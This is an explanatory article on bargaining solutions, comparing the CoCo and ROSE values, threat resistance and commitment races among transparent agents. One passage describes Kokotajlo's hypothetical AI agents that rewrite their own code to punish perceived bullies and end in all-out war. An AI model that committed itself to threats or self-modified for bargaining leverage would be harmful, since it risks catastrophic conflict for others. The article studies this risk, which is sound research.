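Kalai and Kalai defend the CoCo value with a set of axioms that no other solution satisfies. When both players know all the payoffs, they need five:

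- The players reach the largest possible total.
- Adding a constant to a player's payoffs adds the same constant to that player's share.
- Taking away one of a player's actions never raises that player's share.
- A player who comes out ahead in every possible outcome gets at least as much as the other.
- Removing an action that only duplicates a mixture of other actions changes nothing.

They also argue on practical grounds that the theory should recommend one deal as a focal point, because players who can make binding commitments can sustain many different deals, as Tennenholtz and others showed.

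Combined with the others, the third axiom forces Alice to take a loss, even though it looks harmless because a player can ignore an unwanted action. Suppose Bob has only the third action, and Alice has a button that gives her −5 and Bob 95 whatever he does. Bob ends up exactly 100 ahead of her whether or not she presses it. If we subtract any amount less than 100 from all his payoffs, he is still always ahead, so he must get at least as much as Alice. When we add the amount back, his share must be at least 100 more than hers. The largest total is 90, so Bob gets at least 95.

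By the third axiom, giving Bob his other two actions can't lower his share. Then taking away Alice's button can't raise her share, and the total is still 90 because Bob can take the second action. So Bob must get at least 95 in the original game. He can't get more, because no outcome puts him more than 100 ahead.

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor rejects the step in which Bob gets his other actions back. Alice might well pay someone who, through no fault of his own, could do nothing but harm her, but it doesn't follow that she should pay Bob the same amount when he could choose something else. Diffractor compares this to a player in Chicken whose car was built without a steering wheel. A sensible opponent swerves. If the car had a steering wheel, the opponent would expect its driver to swerve sometimes, so the driver would do worse with the extra option.

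The stronger objection is that the CoCo value rewards agents for acquiring threats before they bargain. Diffractor notes that a player who acquires a way to do 1,000 dollars' worth of harm to another can demand 500 dollars for not using it. Suppose the weapon costs 100 dollars to build and nothing to use. If only one player builds it, that player gains 400 dollars and the other loses 500. If both build one, the threats cancel out and each has wasted 100 dollars. Building is better for each player whatever the other does, so the CoCo value creates a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both arm themselves.

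A commenter on the post defended the logic of threats, arguing that agents that choose their policies in advance can decide to go straight in Chicken if talks fail, so it isn't absurd to treat them as committed. But Alice can also choose her policy in advance, and she might choose never to pay.

### Falling back on self-interest

Diffractor's first alternative keeps the equal split but changes the disagreement point to a correlated equilibrium, which the players fall back on if talks fail. In a correlated equilibrium, each player receives a recommended action based on a shared random signal, and nobody can gain by deviating while the others follow their recommendations. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' random choices are independent. Correlated equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, and agents that can carry out joint plans could plausibly also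 coordinate their fallback.

The advantage is that each player's fallback is a best response to the other's. In the game with three actions, Bob's fallback is his first action, which gives him 41. The surplus over (0, 41) is 49, so Alice gets 24.5 and Bob gets 65.5, the same as if he had no third action. The ROSE value, a later proposal, gives Bob less. In the vendors' game, both go to the beach if talks fail, and the result is the same as the CoCo value.

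But this solution can reward a player for giving up options. Suppose the third action gave Bob 40 instead of 0. His fallback is still the first action, which gives him 41, so he gets 65.5. If he makes the first action impossible before the talks, his fallback becomes the third, with payoffs of (−100, 40). The surplus is now 150, and he gets 40 + 75 = 115. He gains 49.5 by destroying an option that was only 1 better for him than the harmful one. A small change in his preferences would have the same effect, and one commenter on the post warned that agents would have an extra incentive to change their preferences before bargaining. Under the CoCo value, Bob gets 115 whether or not he keeps the first action, because that solution already rewards him for the harm he could do.

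Diffractor also names two problems with the proposal, one of which arises with three or more players. Diffractor would like to divide the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each player the average of what they add when players join a group in random order. This requires knowing what each group could achieve without the others, which depends on whether the outsiders work together, fight each other or act alone.

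The other problem is that a game may have many correlated equilibria. The concert game of Stastny and colleagues has one at Bach, with payoffs (4, 1), another at Stravinsky, with payoffs (2, 2), and one for every lottery between the two. Suppose the players can pay each other. The largest total is 5, so with Bach as the fallback there is no surplus to divide and the first player keeps 4. With Stravinsky as the fallback, they split a surplus of 1 and get 2.5 each. With a lottery as the fallback, the first player gets between 2.5 and 4, depending on the odds. The CoCo value gives a single answer, 2.5 each, because the second player can always choose Stravinsky, which prevents the first from getting ahead.

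Another commenter suggested using whatever really happens when bargaining fails, based on cases in which talks had broken down. But two players who have always reached an agreement have no such cases to look at, and in the concert game the first can still call Bach the natural fallback while the second insists on Stravinsky.

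## The ROSE value: a bargaining solution that ignores the power to harm

Falling back on a correlated equilibrium means Bob can't profit from a threat he would rather not carry out, but many games have several such equilibria. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* left this problem open. In 2022, Diffractor proposed a replacement, the ROSE (Random-Order Surplus Extraction) value, which gives a single answer whenever the players can pay each other. The proposal is a forum post, not a refereed paper, and Diffractor was unsure whether its formula was exactly right or only close.

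### Costless buttons

The proposal starts by defining a solution as threat-resistant if giving players buttons that destroy payoffs never changes anyone's share. Each player *i* has one button for every player *j* in the game, which can destroy any amount of *j*'s payoff up to a finite limit *D*ᵢⱼ. Players can press these buttons without penalty alongside any ordinary action. The shares must stay the same whatever the limits are, even if one player has a devastating button and another a useless one.

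The definition covers only harm that costs nothing and doesn't depend on what the victim does. Diffractor also wanted shares to vary continuously, so that a tiny change in payoffs never causes a large change in shares. Together, threat resistance and continuity cover an opponent who gains slightly from doing harm. Suppose Ben would gain one cent by building the wall that costs Ann 30 dollars. An equal split of the gain from leaving it unbuilt would give him about 15 dollars, but a solution that is both continuous and threat-resistant gives him about a cent.

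### When only Bob can act

In the three-action game, Alice can only pay, while Bob chooses between (0, 41), (70, 20) and (−100, 0), with Alice's payoff listed first. Left alone, Bob would take the first action. Alice wants him to take the second, which gives him 21 less, so she pays him 21 to switch. (In practice, she adds a cent so that he has a reason to agree.) Bob ends up with 41 and Alice with 49. In general:

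Bob's share = max *U*_B

Alice's share = max(*U*_A + *U*_B) − max *U*_B

Here *U*_A and *U*_B are the players' payoffs before any payment. The third action doesn't affect either share, because it gives neither the largest total nor Bob's largest payoff. The table shows Bob's share under three solutions, first in the original game and then after two changes.

| Solution | Original game | Third action costs Alice 200 | Third action gives Bob 40, and he gives up the first |
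|---|---|---|---|
| CoCo value | 95 | 145 | 115 |
| Correlated equilibrium, then an equal split | 65.5 | 65.5 | 115 |
| ROSE value | 41 | 41 | 40 |

Under the ROSE value, Bob gains nothing from a more harmful third action, and giving up a good option lowers his payoff by 1 instead of raising it by a large amount. But he also gets none of the 49 that the deal adds to what he could earn alone.

### Why Alice keeps the whole gain

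Diffractor proves that in games where Alice can only pay, any solution that meets five requirements must give this result:

- **Maximin dominance:** each player gets at least their maximin payoff.
- **Threat resistance:** adding the destructive buttons changes nothing.
- **Redundancy invariance:** adding an action that duplicates something Bob can already do changes nothing.
- **Pareto optimality:** the players reach the largest possible total.
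- **Action monotonicity for Bob:** losing an action never raises his share.

The proof starts with a simpler game and turns it into the original one.

1. Suppose Bob can choose only the second action, (70, 20), or a special action that gives (49, 41). Alice can't end up below 49 unless she agrees to pay, and Bob can guarantee himself 41. The total can't exceed 90, so maximin dominance leaves only one solution, (49, 41).
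2. Give Bob buttons that destroy his own or Alice's payoff. By threat resistance, the solution is still (49, 41).
3. Add the first and third actions. Bob could already produce (0, 41) by taking the special action and destroying 49 of Alice's payoff. He could produce (−100, 0) by destroying 149 of hers and 41 of his own. By redundancy invariance, the solution stays the same.
4. Remove the special action and the destructive buttons. By action monotonicity, Bob now gets at most 41. By maximin dominance, he gets at least 41, because he can still take the first action. The second action still makes a total of 90 possible, so Pareto optimality gives Alice the other 49.

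Only the original three actions remain. The same steps work in any game of this kind, because the special action always gives Bob his highest payoff and gives Alice the rest of the largest total.

Someone who thinks Bob deserves part of the gain has to reject one of the five requirements. Suppose the players split the gain equally, starting from whatever Bob would do alone, and Bob breaks ties in Alice's favor. In the first three steps he gets 41, because he would take the special action, which leaves nothing to gain. When he loses that action in the fourth step, he falls back on (0, 41) and his share rises to 65.5, which violates action monotonicity. That requirement is plausible here, since Bob could otherwise profit by destroying his own options, but it is also the one Diffractor gives up in general when both players can act.

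### Taking turns to move first

When both players have actions, each may want to commit first, as in Chicken. Diffractor's solution is to work out what would happen if one player moved first and if the other did, then average the two results.

Suppose player 1 moves first:

1. Player 1 commits to a strategy, which may be random. Player 2 would normally choose whatever response is best for player 2.
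2. Player 1 pays player 2 just enough to choose the response with the largest total instead. Player 1 keeps the difference between that total and what player 2 could have gotten from a selfish response. Player 1 chooses the strategy that makes this difference, called the extractable surplus, as large as possible.
3. Player 2 then offers a better plan. If both do what maximizes their total over all possible strategies, player 1 still gets the extractable surplus, plus a cent, and player 2 keeps the rest.

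With *x* for player 1's strategy and *y* for player 2's, the extractable surplus is

*S*₁ = max over *x* of [max over *y* of (*U*₁ + *U*₂) − max over *y* of *U*₂]

We get *S*₂ by swapping the players. If *M* is the largest total they can reach together, player 1 gets *S*₁ when moving first and *M* − *S*₂ when moving second. The average is player 1's ROSE value:

*M*/2 + (*S*₁ − *S*₂)/2

The ROSE value is half the joint maximum plus half the difference between what each player could extract by moving first. The CoCo value has the same form, but its difference term measures who would come out ahead in a fight. A destructive button doesn't help a player extract more, because it lowers the total and the other player's best selfish payoff by the same amount.

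In the three-action game, *M* is 90. Alice can extract 90 − 41 = 49 by moving first. Bob can extract 41, the payoff from his best action, because Alice has no response to choose. Alice therefore gets 45 + (49 − 41)/2 = 49, as before.

The hot-dog vendors are a better test, because both have a choice. The table lists what they earn in dollars.

| First vendor | Second vendor | First earns | Second earns | Total |
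|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Airport | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Airport | Beach | 40 | 200 | 240 |
| Beach | Airport | 100 | 80 | 180 |
| Beach | Beach | 50 | 100 | 150 |

If the first vendor commits first, he does best by choosing the beach. The second vendor would join him there and earn 100 dollars, so he pays her 20 to go to the airport and keeps 80. She then offers him 80 dollars to follow the best overall plan, in which he goes to the airport and she goes to the beach. She keeps 160.

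If the second vendor commits first, she also chooses the beach. The first vendor could join her and earn 50 dollars, so she pays him 10 on top of the 40 he earns at the airport and keeps 190. On average, he gets 65 and she gets 175, compared with 95 and 145 under the CoCo value. Neither vendor threatens the other in this game, so the ROSE value does more than remove threats from the CoCo value. It also favors the vendor who gains more from committing first.

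The second mover can see the probabilities in the first mover's strategy but not the action that results. Alex Mennen suggested a game that shows why. Alice chooses heads, tails or pass, and Bob chooses heads or tails. Bob pays Alice 1 if they match, she pays him 1 if they don't, and he pays her 0.5 if she passes. Bob can limit his average loss to 0.5 by choosing at random. But if the second mover could see the actual choice, Alice would win 0.5 by moving first and 1 by moving second. Bob's average loss over the two orders would then be 0.75, which is more than he has to lose. When players can see only probabilities, Alice wins 0.5 in either order.

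### Caps, then an equal split

Yudkowsky's way of resisting unfair demands leads to the same shares. Suppose each vendor thinks it is fair to get what they could extract by moving first. The first vendor claims 80 of the 240 dollars, which leaves 160 for the second. She claims 190, which leaves 50 for him. If each caps the other's payoff at what their own claim leaves, they get 50 and 160, and they waste 30 dollars. Diffractor treats this as the disagreement point. The vendors then split the missing 30 dollars equally, which gives them 65 and 175. (In games where both would rather move second, each claims the second mover's share instead.)

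The first part of this procedure is Armstrong's rule, under which each side gets what the other thinks is fair. But the last step gives each vendor 15 dollars more than the other's cap allows. If bargainers could choose their claims freely, sharing the waste like this would reward them for claiming more. Here the claims follow from the payoffs, so a vendor can't raise a claim just by professing a different idea of fairness. This protection works only if both vendors have agreed to calculate their claims this way. Even then, a player may still raise a claim by acquiring new actions.

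### A bomb in the group house

To extend the solution to more than two players, Diffractor first tried the Shapley value, each player's average contribution to a group that forms in random order. A natural way to value each group is to treat it and everyone outside it as two large players, then apply the two-player ROSE value. This method extends the CoCo value to many players, but it fails badly for the ROSE value.

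Diffractor's example is a group house with a bomb that will explode unless someone puts a dollar in it. The bomb counts as a player, with a payoff of 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't. If two housemates each get 100 when the house survives and 0 when it explodes, the three players' best total is 199. Since the bomb can guarantee itself 0 by exploding, any workable agreement has to pay it the full dollar.

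The bomb adds 0 if it joins the group first or last. If it joins after one housemate and before the other, it adds −1, because the side with the bomb has to pay the dollar and the bomb has just moved from the other housemate's side to the group's. The bomb's Shapley value is therefore −1/3, so the housemates pay it only 67 cents and it explodes. With nine housemates, the bomb's value is −0.80 and they pay it 20 cents.

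The repair is to put all the players in a random order and let each extract surplus from the others, without grouping them into two sides. Let *V*(*a*:*b*) be what players *a* through *b* in this order can secure together, given what the players before *b* have done. For the last player, *n*, *V*(*a*:*n*) is the largest total that players *a* through *n* can get from *n*'s choice. For everyone else,

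*V*(*a*:*b*) = max over *b*'s strategies of [*V*(*a*:*b*+1) − *V*(*b*+1:*b*+1)]

Players join the group one at a time. Player *b*'s share is the most that players 1 through *b* can secure, minus the most that players 1 through *b* − 1 can secure. The ROSE value is each player's average share over all possible orders of joining.

With two housemates, the bomb's share is 0 in every order, which means it always gets its dollar. In each order, exactly one housemate pays the dollar. Each housemate pays in half the orders, so each gets 99.50 on average. With two players, the rule reduces to the earlier formula.

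### What holds and what remains open

The table summarizes the properties of the ROSE value when players can pay each other. "Proved" means that Diffractor claims a proof.

| Property | Status |
|---|---|
| The shares add up to the largest possible total | Proved |
| Adding costless destructive buttons changes nothing | Proved |
| Every player gets at least their maximin payoff | Proved |
| No player gets more than their highest payoff in the game without side payments | Proved |
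| Small changes in payoffs cause only small changes in shares | Proved |
| Adding redundant actions, or payments as actions, changes nothing | Proved |
| Identical players get equal shares | Proved |
| The shares from two independent games add up | Proved |
| Having more actions never hurts | False in general; proved for the first player in a given order |
| A group's share depends only on a two-player game against everyone else | False |
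| A player who is ahead in every outcome gets at least as much | Not proved |
| No other solution satisfies a natural set of axioms | Proved when one player can only pay |

Diffractor later found a similar uniqueness proof for two players who can both act, but thought its axioms were not obvious enough to be fully satisfying.

A player can lose a lot by gaining an action. Suppose Alice gains an action that gives her −5 and Bob 95 whatever he does. If Bob moves first, he can extract 95 by committing to the third action, which would make Alice lose 100 unless she uses her new one. Alice can still extract 49 by moving first, so Bob's ROSE value is 45 + (95 − 49)/2 = 68. Because the new action lets Alice give in to Bob's threat, her share falls from 49 to 22.

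The reason for averaging over orders is also unsettled. Diffractor stops the analysis where the second mover simply chooses the best response. If the second mover could also commit to a policy, each player would want to punish the other for not yielding, and the first mover could reply with a policy about policies. DiGiovanni, in *Taboo “equilibrium”*, objects to explanations in which a bargainer "reasons as if he moves first", unless the explanation states what he believes about others and why he expects this to work. The criticism applies to the ROSE value, which the article doesn't discuss, because nobody moves first in the vendors' game and the two orders don't describe what either vendor believes. Diffractor lists a derivation from more basic assumptions about agents as an open question.

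Diffractor also has no version for players with private information, and no efficient way to calculate the shares in a given order. With an efficient method, one could sample random orders instead of going through all of them, which for ten players means more than 3.6 million. *Looking for intuitions to extend bargaining notions* (ProgramCrafter, 2024) suggests, but doesn't develop, a variant in which every payment loses part of its value on the way and another that averages over sequences in which players may act more than once.

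### Without a common currency

If the players can't pay each other in a currency they value alike, Diffractor invents one. The slope of the Pareto frontier at a chosen point shows how much of one player's utility it takes to gain a unit of the other's, which gives an exchange rate. Diffractor converts everyone's payoffs into the imaginary currency at that rate, calculates the ROSE values and converts them back. The result usually lies beyond the frontier, where the players can't reach it. If the result is the chosen point itself, that point is a ROSE equilibrium.

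Nobody has shown that every game has a ROSE value. Diffractor proved a general existence theorem for equilibria of this type, but the ROSE value fails one of its conditions. When the exchange rate makes one player's utility almost worthless, converting that player's share of the currency back into utility means dividing by a number close to zero. The theorem therefore requires the share to stay above zero, as it would if others rewarded the player well for any small benefit the player could give them. Under the ROSE value, they give only enough to persuade the player, and that amount also shrinks to zero. Diffractor hoped to repair the proof.

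In a pure bargaining problem, where two players get a deal only if they agree on one, a simple geometric rule identifies ROSE points. Alice's maximum is the most she could get without leaving Bob worse off than at the disagreement point, and Bob's maximum is defined the same way. On a graph with Alice's payoff on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical, a vertical line marks her maximum and a horizontal line marks his. A point on the Pareto frontier is a ROSE point if a sloping line touches the frontier there without crossing it, and the point lies exactly halfway between the places where that line meets the other two.

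Suppose a seller values a widget at 5 dollars and a buyer values it at 13. Of the prices both would accept, 5 is best for the buyer and 13 is best for the seller. The ROSE point is the price halfway between them, 9. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions give the same price. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* explains that when both sides value money at a constant rate and have enough of it, the Pareto frontier becomes a straight line and all three solutions agree.

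The rules give different results when Ann and Ben divide 10 dollars and Ben can use at most 5. The ROSE point gives Ann 7.50 dollars and Ben 2.50, so it favors Ann even more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does. They would get the same amounts on average by tossing a coin to decide who chooses the division, if Ann takes all 10 dollars when she wins and Ben takes 5 and leaves her the rest when he wins. Every ROSE point is at least as good for both players as such a toss, in which the winner may ask for anything that doesn't make the loser walk away. Diffractor recommends this comparison as a practical test for any proposed deal. The equal split fails the test because it gives Ann only 5 dollars, less than the 7.50 she would average from the toss.

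The disagreement point affects the ROSE value only when it limits what a player can ask for. Suppose two players can choose among the deals (10, 0), (9, 5), (5, 9) and (0, 10), including lotteries over them, and get (0, 0) if they disagree. One ROSE point is (7, 7), which is also the Nash bargaining solution. If the disagreement payoffs change to (−20, 0), the Nash solution moves to (5, 9). The ROSE point stays at (7, 7), because neither player's best acceptable deal has changed. If instead the second player can get 5 without a deal, the first can no longer ask for more than 9, and the ROSE point moves to (6.5, 7.5).

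With the original disagreement point, however, (9, 5) and (5, 9) are also ROSE points. The first player prefers (9, 5) and the second prefers (5, 9), so they still have something to bargain over. This doesn't happen when players can pay each other in a common currency, because the exchange rate is then fixed and the ROSE value is unique.

### The baker who can't recover his costs

A commenter on Diffractor's post imagined a baker, Bob, who has already baked some bread and can give it to Alice or throw it away. The bread is worth nothing to him now, so under the ROSE value Alice pays him one cent for it, even if he spent a dollar on ingredients, and a baker who expects to lose money this way won't bake.

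Bob could phone Alice before baking. If she knows she will want the bread and values it at more than a dollar, she would agree to pay $1.01. If there is only a 50% chance that she will want it, she could pay $1.01 in either case, or $2.02 only when she wants it. The commenter noted that the deal gets more complicated if she might want the bread a lot or only a little, because the average payment still has to be $1.01, but Alice would rather pay less than that in each case. An early agreement covers Bob's costs, but his profit is only one cent.

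The widget seller gets half the gain, while the baker gets almost nothing. The difference comes from which actions the model includes. Suppose the finished bread is worth 4 dollars to Alice:

- If Bob can only hand over the bread or throw it away, he gets 0 and she gets 4.
- If Bob can name a price that Alice must accept or refuse, he can extract all 4 dollars by moving first and she can extract nothing. His ROSE value is 4.
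- If they have to agree on a price, each can extract 4 by moving first, and they get 2 each.

The formula therefore doesn't determine how to divide the gain from a sale until we decide who is entitled to set terms. In practice, bakers name prices, so the one-cent result is a weak objection to using the ROSE value for ordinary trade. But the result raises a harder problem, because a threat can take the same form as a price.

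### Threats that depend on the response

Threat resistance covers buttons that destroy the same amount no matter what the victim does. Diffractor acknowledges that a player can still profit from conditional threats, which do harm only if the victim makes a choice the player dislikes.

Suppose Bob can grow wheat, worth 100 to him and nothing to Alice, or flowers, worth 10 to her and nothing to him. If Alice can only pay, she gets 0 and Bob gets 100. A device that burns the field whatever he grows doesn't change this. But suppose she has a spray that kills only wheat and would leave Bob with a loss of 20. If she moves first, she can commit to spraying, and Bob's best response is to grow flowers, which gives her 10. Bob then offers her 10 not to spray, grows wheat and keeps 90. If he moves first, he still gets 100. Averaged over the two cases, Alice gets 5 and Bob gets 95.

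Alice would also get 5 if the spray caused Bob a loss of 200. This supports Diffractor's claim that the reward for such a threat is proportional to what the threatener gets out of it, not to the harm it could do. Diffractor considers this a large improvement on the CoCo value. If both players can fine-tune their threats, whoever moves first can get their favorite outcome, so the solution comes close to tossing a coin to decide who gets their way.

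But the limit gives less protection when a threat can depend on payment. Suppose Ben can commit to building the wall unless Ann pays him a sum he names, and Ann is able to pay it. If he moves first, he can extract up to 30 dollars, the amount she would lose if he built the wall. Ann can extract nothing by moving first, so Ben's ROSE value is 15 dollars. If the wall would cost her 300 dollars, his ROSE value is 150 dollars. The CoCo value gives him slightly less in the original case, 14 dollars, because it counts the 2 dollars he would spend on the wall.

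If Ben's only options are to build the wall or not, his ROSE value is zero. The protection therefore depends on leaving conditional demands out of his list of actions. That is a serious weakness for transparent bargainers, because their programs can easily carry out such demands.

It is hard to exclude these demands without excluding legitimate ones. One reader pointed out that a conditional threat is difficult to distinguish from an offer to reward a particular choice. Another questioned whether a solution should resist all conditional harm. An owner who can defend their gold makes stealing it a worse option for a thief, but it would be strange to treat this defense as a threat that the thief should ignore. Both this case and the baker's seem to require a prior view about who owns what, which the payoffs alone don't provide.

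Diffractor later announced a successor meant to resist conditional threats, then found that it didn't. Diffractor said a second candidate "provably evades the conditional-threat issue" but still needed a lot of work. As of December 2024, Diffractor had since posted several times on decision theory and related mathematics, but no later post presented this solution.

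## Can a bargainer win by committing first?

The reduced-probability rule works by leading a proposer who learns of it to adjust his demand, so it can't deter one who has already committed to an unfair demand. If committing this way is advantageous, bargainers have a reason to do it before they know whom they will face, and their commitments may conflict.

### A rock with 9 dollars painted on it

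An example from online discussions is a rock with "9 dollars" painted on it. The rock stands for a proposer in the ultimatum game who demands 9 of the 10 dollars and can't change his mind. A responder who simply picks the better option takes the remaining dollar rather than nothing. The rock then gets 9 dollars, whereas a thoughtful proposer who offers an equal split gets 5. One commenter concluded that the rock is more rational than the responder.

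The rock does much worse against a responder who considers an equal split fair and resists larger demands. If she follows the reduced-probability rule with a slope of 0.1, the rock averages $4.60, like any other proposer who demands $9. If she rejects every unfair offer, the rock gets nothing.

Yudkowsky concludes that bargainers race to commit first only if they respond foolishly to committed opponents. He would answer any unfair demand with the reduced-probability rule, however early the other side made it. Samin agrees, and claims that threatening his responder never benefits the other side because she considers only the demand and ignores what led to it.

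If the proposer knows the responder's policy, committing first to an unfair demand doesn't help him, because every unfair demand earns him less than a fair offer. But suppose he must fix his demand before he knows which responder he will meet. Some responders are soft and take any offer, and the rest follow the reduced-probability rule with a slope of 0.1. Demanding 9 dollars instead of the fair 5 gains him 4 dollars against each soft responder and loses him 0.40 on average against each of the others, so it pays if more than about 9% of responders are soft. If the others instead reject every unfair demand, he loses 5 dollars against each of them, and the demand pays only if more than about 56% are soft.

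The rule's leniency saves the responder some money when she faces a bargainer who has already committed to an unfair demand, but it also makes such a commitment less risky.

### Two drivers who refuse to swerve

Mistaken commitments do more harm in Chicken. In Samin's version, a driver gets 5 by going straight while the other swerves, and −100 in a crash. Tossing a fair coin to decide who swerves gives each driver an average of 2, so the driver who swerves must get −1. If one driver visibly throws away her steering wheel, the other does better to swerve, and the first driver gets 5. If both do this at the same moment, they crash and each gets −100.

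The drivers can crash even if neither wants to exploit the other. Suppose one thinks a coin toss is fair, while the other thinks she should have priority because she is driving to a hospital. Both have resolved, purely in self-defense, never to give in to threats. Each sees the other's refusal to yield as a threat, so neither swerves and both get −100.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes a similar clash between two artificial agents that each change their own code to resist and heavily punish bullies. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its limit. When they meet years later, they are locked into all-out war. Ann and Ben disagreed for the same reason, but they could lose only 10 dollars.

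Samin's driver avoids most of these crashes by swerving 97% of the time, so an opponent committed to going straight averages 1.85 and she averages −3.97. If everyone else follows Samin's rule or always swerves, a driver gains by committing to go straight as long as more than about 5% of the others always swerve.

But a committed driver may also meet another committed driver. If one driver in a hundred has made the same commitment, going straight beats following Samin's rule only if more than about 35% of drivers always swerve. The main deterrent in this game is therefore the risk of meeting another committed driver, and a driver who thinks she is unusually quick to commit may underestimate it.

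### Why hurry?

Kokotajlo attributes the rush to commit first to consequentialists, by which he means agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences and don't care whether someone created their present options maliciously. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they fear for their reputation.

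Among transparent bargainers, whoever commits first controls the others. The order depends on what each agent has learned about the others when it chooses, not on clock time. Suppose Ben predicts that Ann will insist on 9 dollars next year, so he writes a program today that will accept 1. Ben acted first, but Ann's demand determined his choice, so in effect she committed first.

Thinking about the other side is risky because Ben may discover that Ann will never yield, and then his best reply is to yield. He could avoid this by committing to a high demand before he thinks about her. If Ann reasons the same way, both commit when they know least. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing a growing pot or taking most of it. Both gain if they keep passing, but each would like to take the pot just before the other does.

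One objection is that intelligent agents would see the danger and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they do have a reason to keep thinking, but the race pushes them to stop earlier than they otherwise would. Another objection is that people rarely carry out terrible threats. He answers that altering a program is much easier than giving a person a lifelong resolve, and that some artificial agents may be harder to retaliate against. He thinks the stakes justify more work on preventing disaster, though he doesn't claim that disaster is likely. A few years earlier, he had resolved to follow one of these theories himself, and he is now glad he couldn't make the resolution binding.

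A simpler defense is to avoid learning what the other side has committed to, since a commitment influences only those who know about it. In a game of chicken, throwing away the steering wheel achieves nothing if the other driver is blindfolded. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* similarly proposed that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) avoid simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment. Within days, the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw and withdrew this part of the argument, but still hoped the proposal could limit the damage when commitments overlap slightly.

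In a game of Chicken, a blindfold stops a driver from being influenced by the other driver's commitments, but it doesn't prevent a crash. If she has thrown away her steering wheel anyway, perhaps because she didn't know about the blindfold, he can't see that he needs to swerve. Similarly, an agent that doesn't look at its opponent's commitments can still end up in a conflict that harms both sides.

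### Policies about policies

Agents that look at each other's policies face a regress. Suppose Ann is about to respond to Ben in the ultimatum game, and each can choose a policy that depends on the other's.

1. Ann adopts the reduced-probability rule. If Ben reads it before choosing his own policy, he offers 5 dollars.
2. Ben instead adopts a policy that offers 1 dollar to responders who accept everything and nothing to those who follow Ann's rule. If Ann reads this before choosing, she accepts everything, because 1 dollar is better than nothing.
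3. Ann instead adopts a policy that rejects every offer from a proposer who punishes her rule. If Ben reads this before choosing, he drops the punishment and offers 5 dollars.

Ben can answer with a policy that punishes Ann for her new one, and so on. Each policy works only if the other side chooses afterward, and the game has no rule for who chooses last. In a gentler version, Ben punishes Ann in proportion to the gap between her idea of a fair share and his, just as she punishes his demands under her rule.

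Yudkowsky denies that sufficiently smart agents would play this way. He expects them to choose policies that give nobody a reason to aim for a higher level than their opponent. If someone tried it anyway, he would refuse every offer below 9 dollars, however sophisticated that opponent was. A critic replied that wanting nobody to gain from being more sophisticated is itself a standard of fairness, one level up. Other agents may not share that standard, and an agent who refuses an offer also loses whatever the other side offered.

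The philosopher Derek Parfit described an early version of the problem in 1984. Two people share an island, and one has a bomb that would kill them both. He forces the other to work for him by threatening to set it off. Each can see the other's dispositions. He always carries out his threats, but he never makes one that he expects to leave him worse off. The victim can therefore end her slavery by becoming someone who ignores threats. Parfit notes that this works because the threatener has foolishly failed to threaten that he would ignore such a change. That further threat would be the next step in the regress.

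At the end of Parfit's story, the threatener forgets that she has changed and demands a coconut she has just picked. She refuses, and he blows them both up. Parfit thinks it was rational for her to acquire the disposition to refuse but irrational to act on it when she knew the result. Under Yudkowsky's logical decision theory, an agent chooses a procedure and all its outputs together, so the disposition and the act can't be judged separately. On either view, a policy of refusal can be the best one available and still get the person who adopts it killed, because someone else forgot about it or never knew.

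### Acting as if one had committed earlier

Some decision theorists hope that updatelessness can end the race to commit first. An updateless agent follows the plan that would have looked best before it received its information. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, he asks you for 100 dollars. On tails, he gives you 1,000 dollars if he predicts that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth 450 dollars on average, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing heads, when paying only loses it money.

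An updateless agent doesn't need to hurry to commit. It can study its opponent for as long as it likes and then do what it would have committed to doing at the start. Yudkowsky therefore rejects the idea that such agents should fear information.

It is hard to say what Ann and Ben would have wanted before they learned each other's demands. At that point, Ann has to decide whether her demand should depend on Ben's. If it does, he can exploit this by demanding more, but if it doesn't, their demands may clash. Her answer depends on how likely she thinks Ben is to yield, and two agents can start with different beliefs about each other.

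DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), accepts that updatelessness prevents some mistakes. If an agent would have committed to one impartial rule only because it hadn't thought of a better one, it can still switch when it learns of the better rule. But if two updateless agents both ignore information that would weaken their bargaining positions, they are again playing Chicken with simultaneous moves. Each goes straight if it was confident enough at the outset that the other would swerve.

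One suggestion is that an agent should ignore what it observes about its opponent's commitments but always use what it works out by reasoning. It would then never have a motive to avoid thinking, so the race to commit would stop before it led to ignorant commitments. Critics answered that the distinction between observing and reasoning may not be sharp, and that an agent who follows this rule can still lose to one who doesn't.

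### The argument works in both directions

DiGiovanni works at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between advanced AI systems. He uses "Fair Policy" to mean making a fair demand and rejecting unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. He argues that even if everyone who makes a fair demand agrees on what is fair, the policy solves the whole problem only under one of two assumptions, neither of which he finds plausible.

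The first assumption is that virtually all agents capable of high-stakes bargaining adopt the Fair Policy. If they have to commit before they can communicate, they would need to reason so similarly that each can treat its own choice as settling the other's. DiGiovanni gives several reasons for doubt:

- Agents may have to bargain before they have become very good at it.
- Two agents can accept the same decision theory but differ in how they model the situation, which evidence they notice and how they approximate difficult calculations.
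- No method of bargaining is best in general, because its success depends on the other bargainers. Agents that learned from different opponents may therefore have learned different methods.

The second assumption is that the other side will choose its policy in response to yours. But you chose yours without responding to theirs, to avoid being exploited. They may have reasoned the same way, and chosen an unconditional demand because they expected many agents to comply.

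A target and a threatener each have to decide whether to let their strategy depend on the other's, and at first sight their reasons are the same. A target benefits from ignoring threats because threateners who know this will leave her alone, and a threatener benefits from ignoring refusals because targets who know this will give in. A commenter suggested that an agent could lower its demand after seeing that its opponent will refuse high ones. DiGiovanni replied that this reasoning "can just be turned on its head" by the agent that commits to the high demand. Another researcher at the Center made the same point in a comment on Samin's post.

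This argument is against the claim that a good enough policy of refusal removes the danger. It doesn't imply that threats will succeed or that every agent will reason this way. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but thinks the usual arguments for this are too confident.

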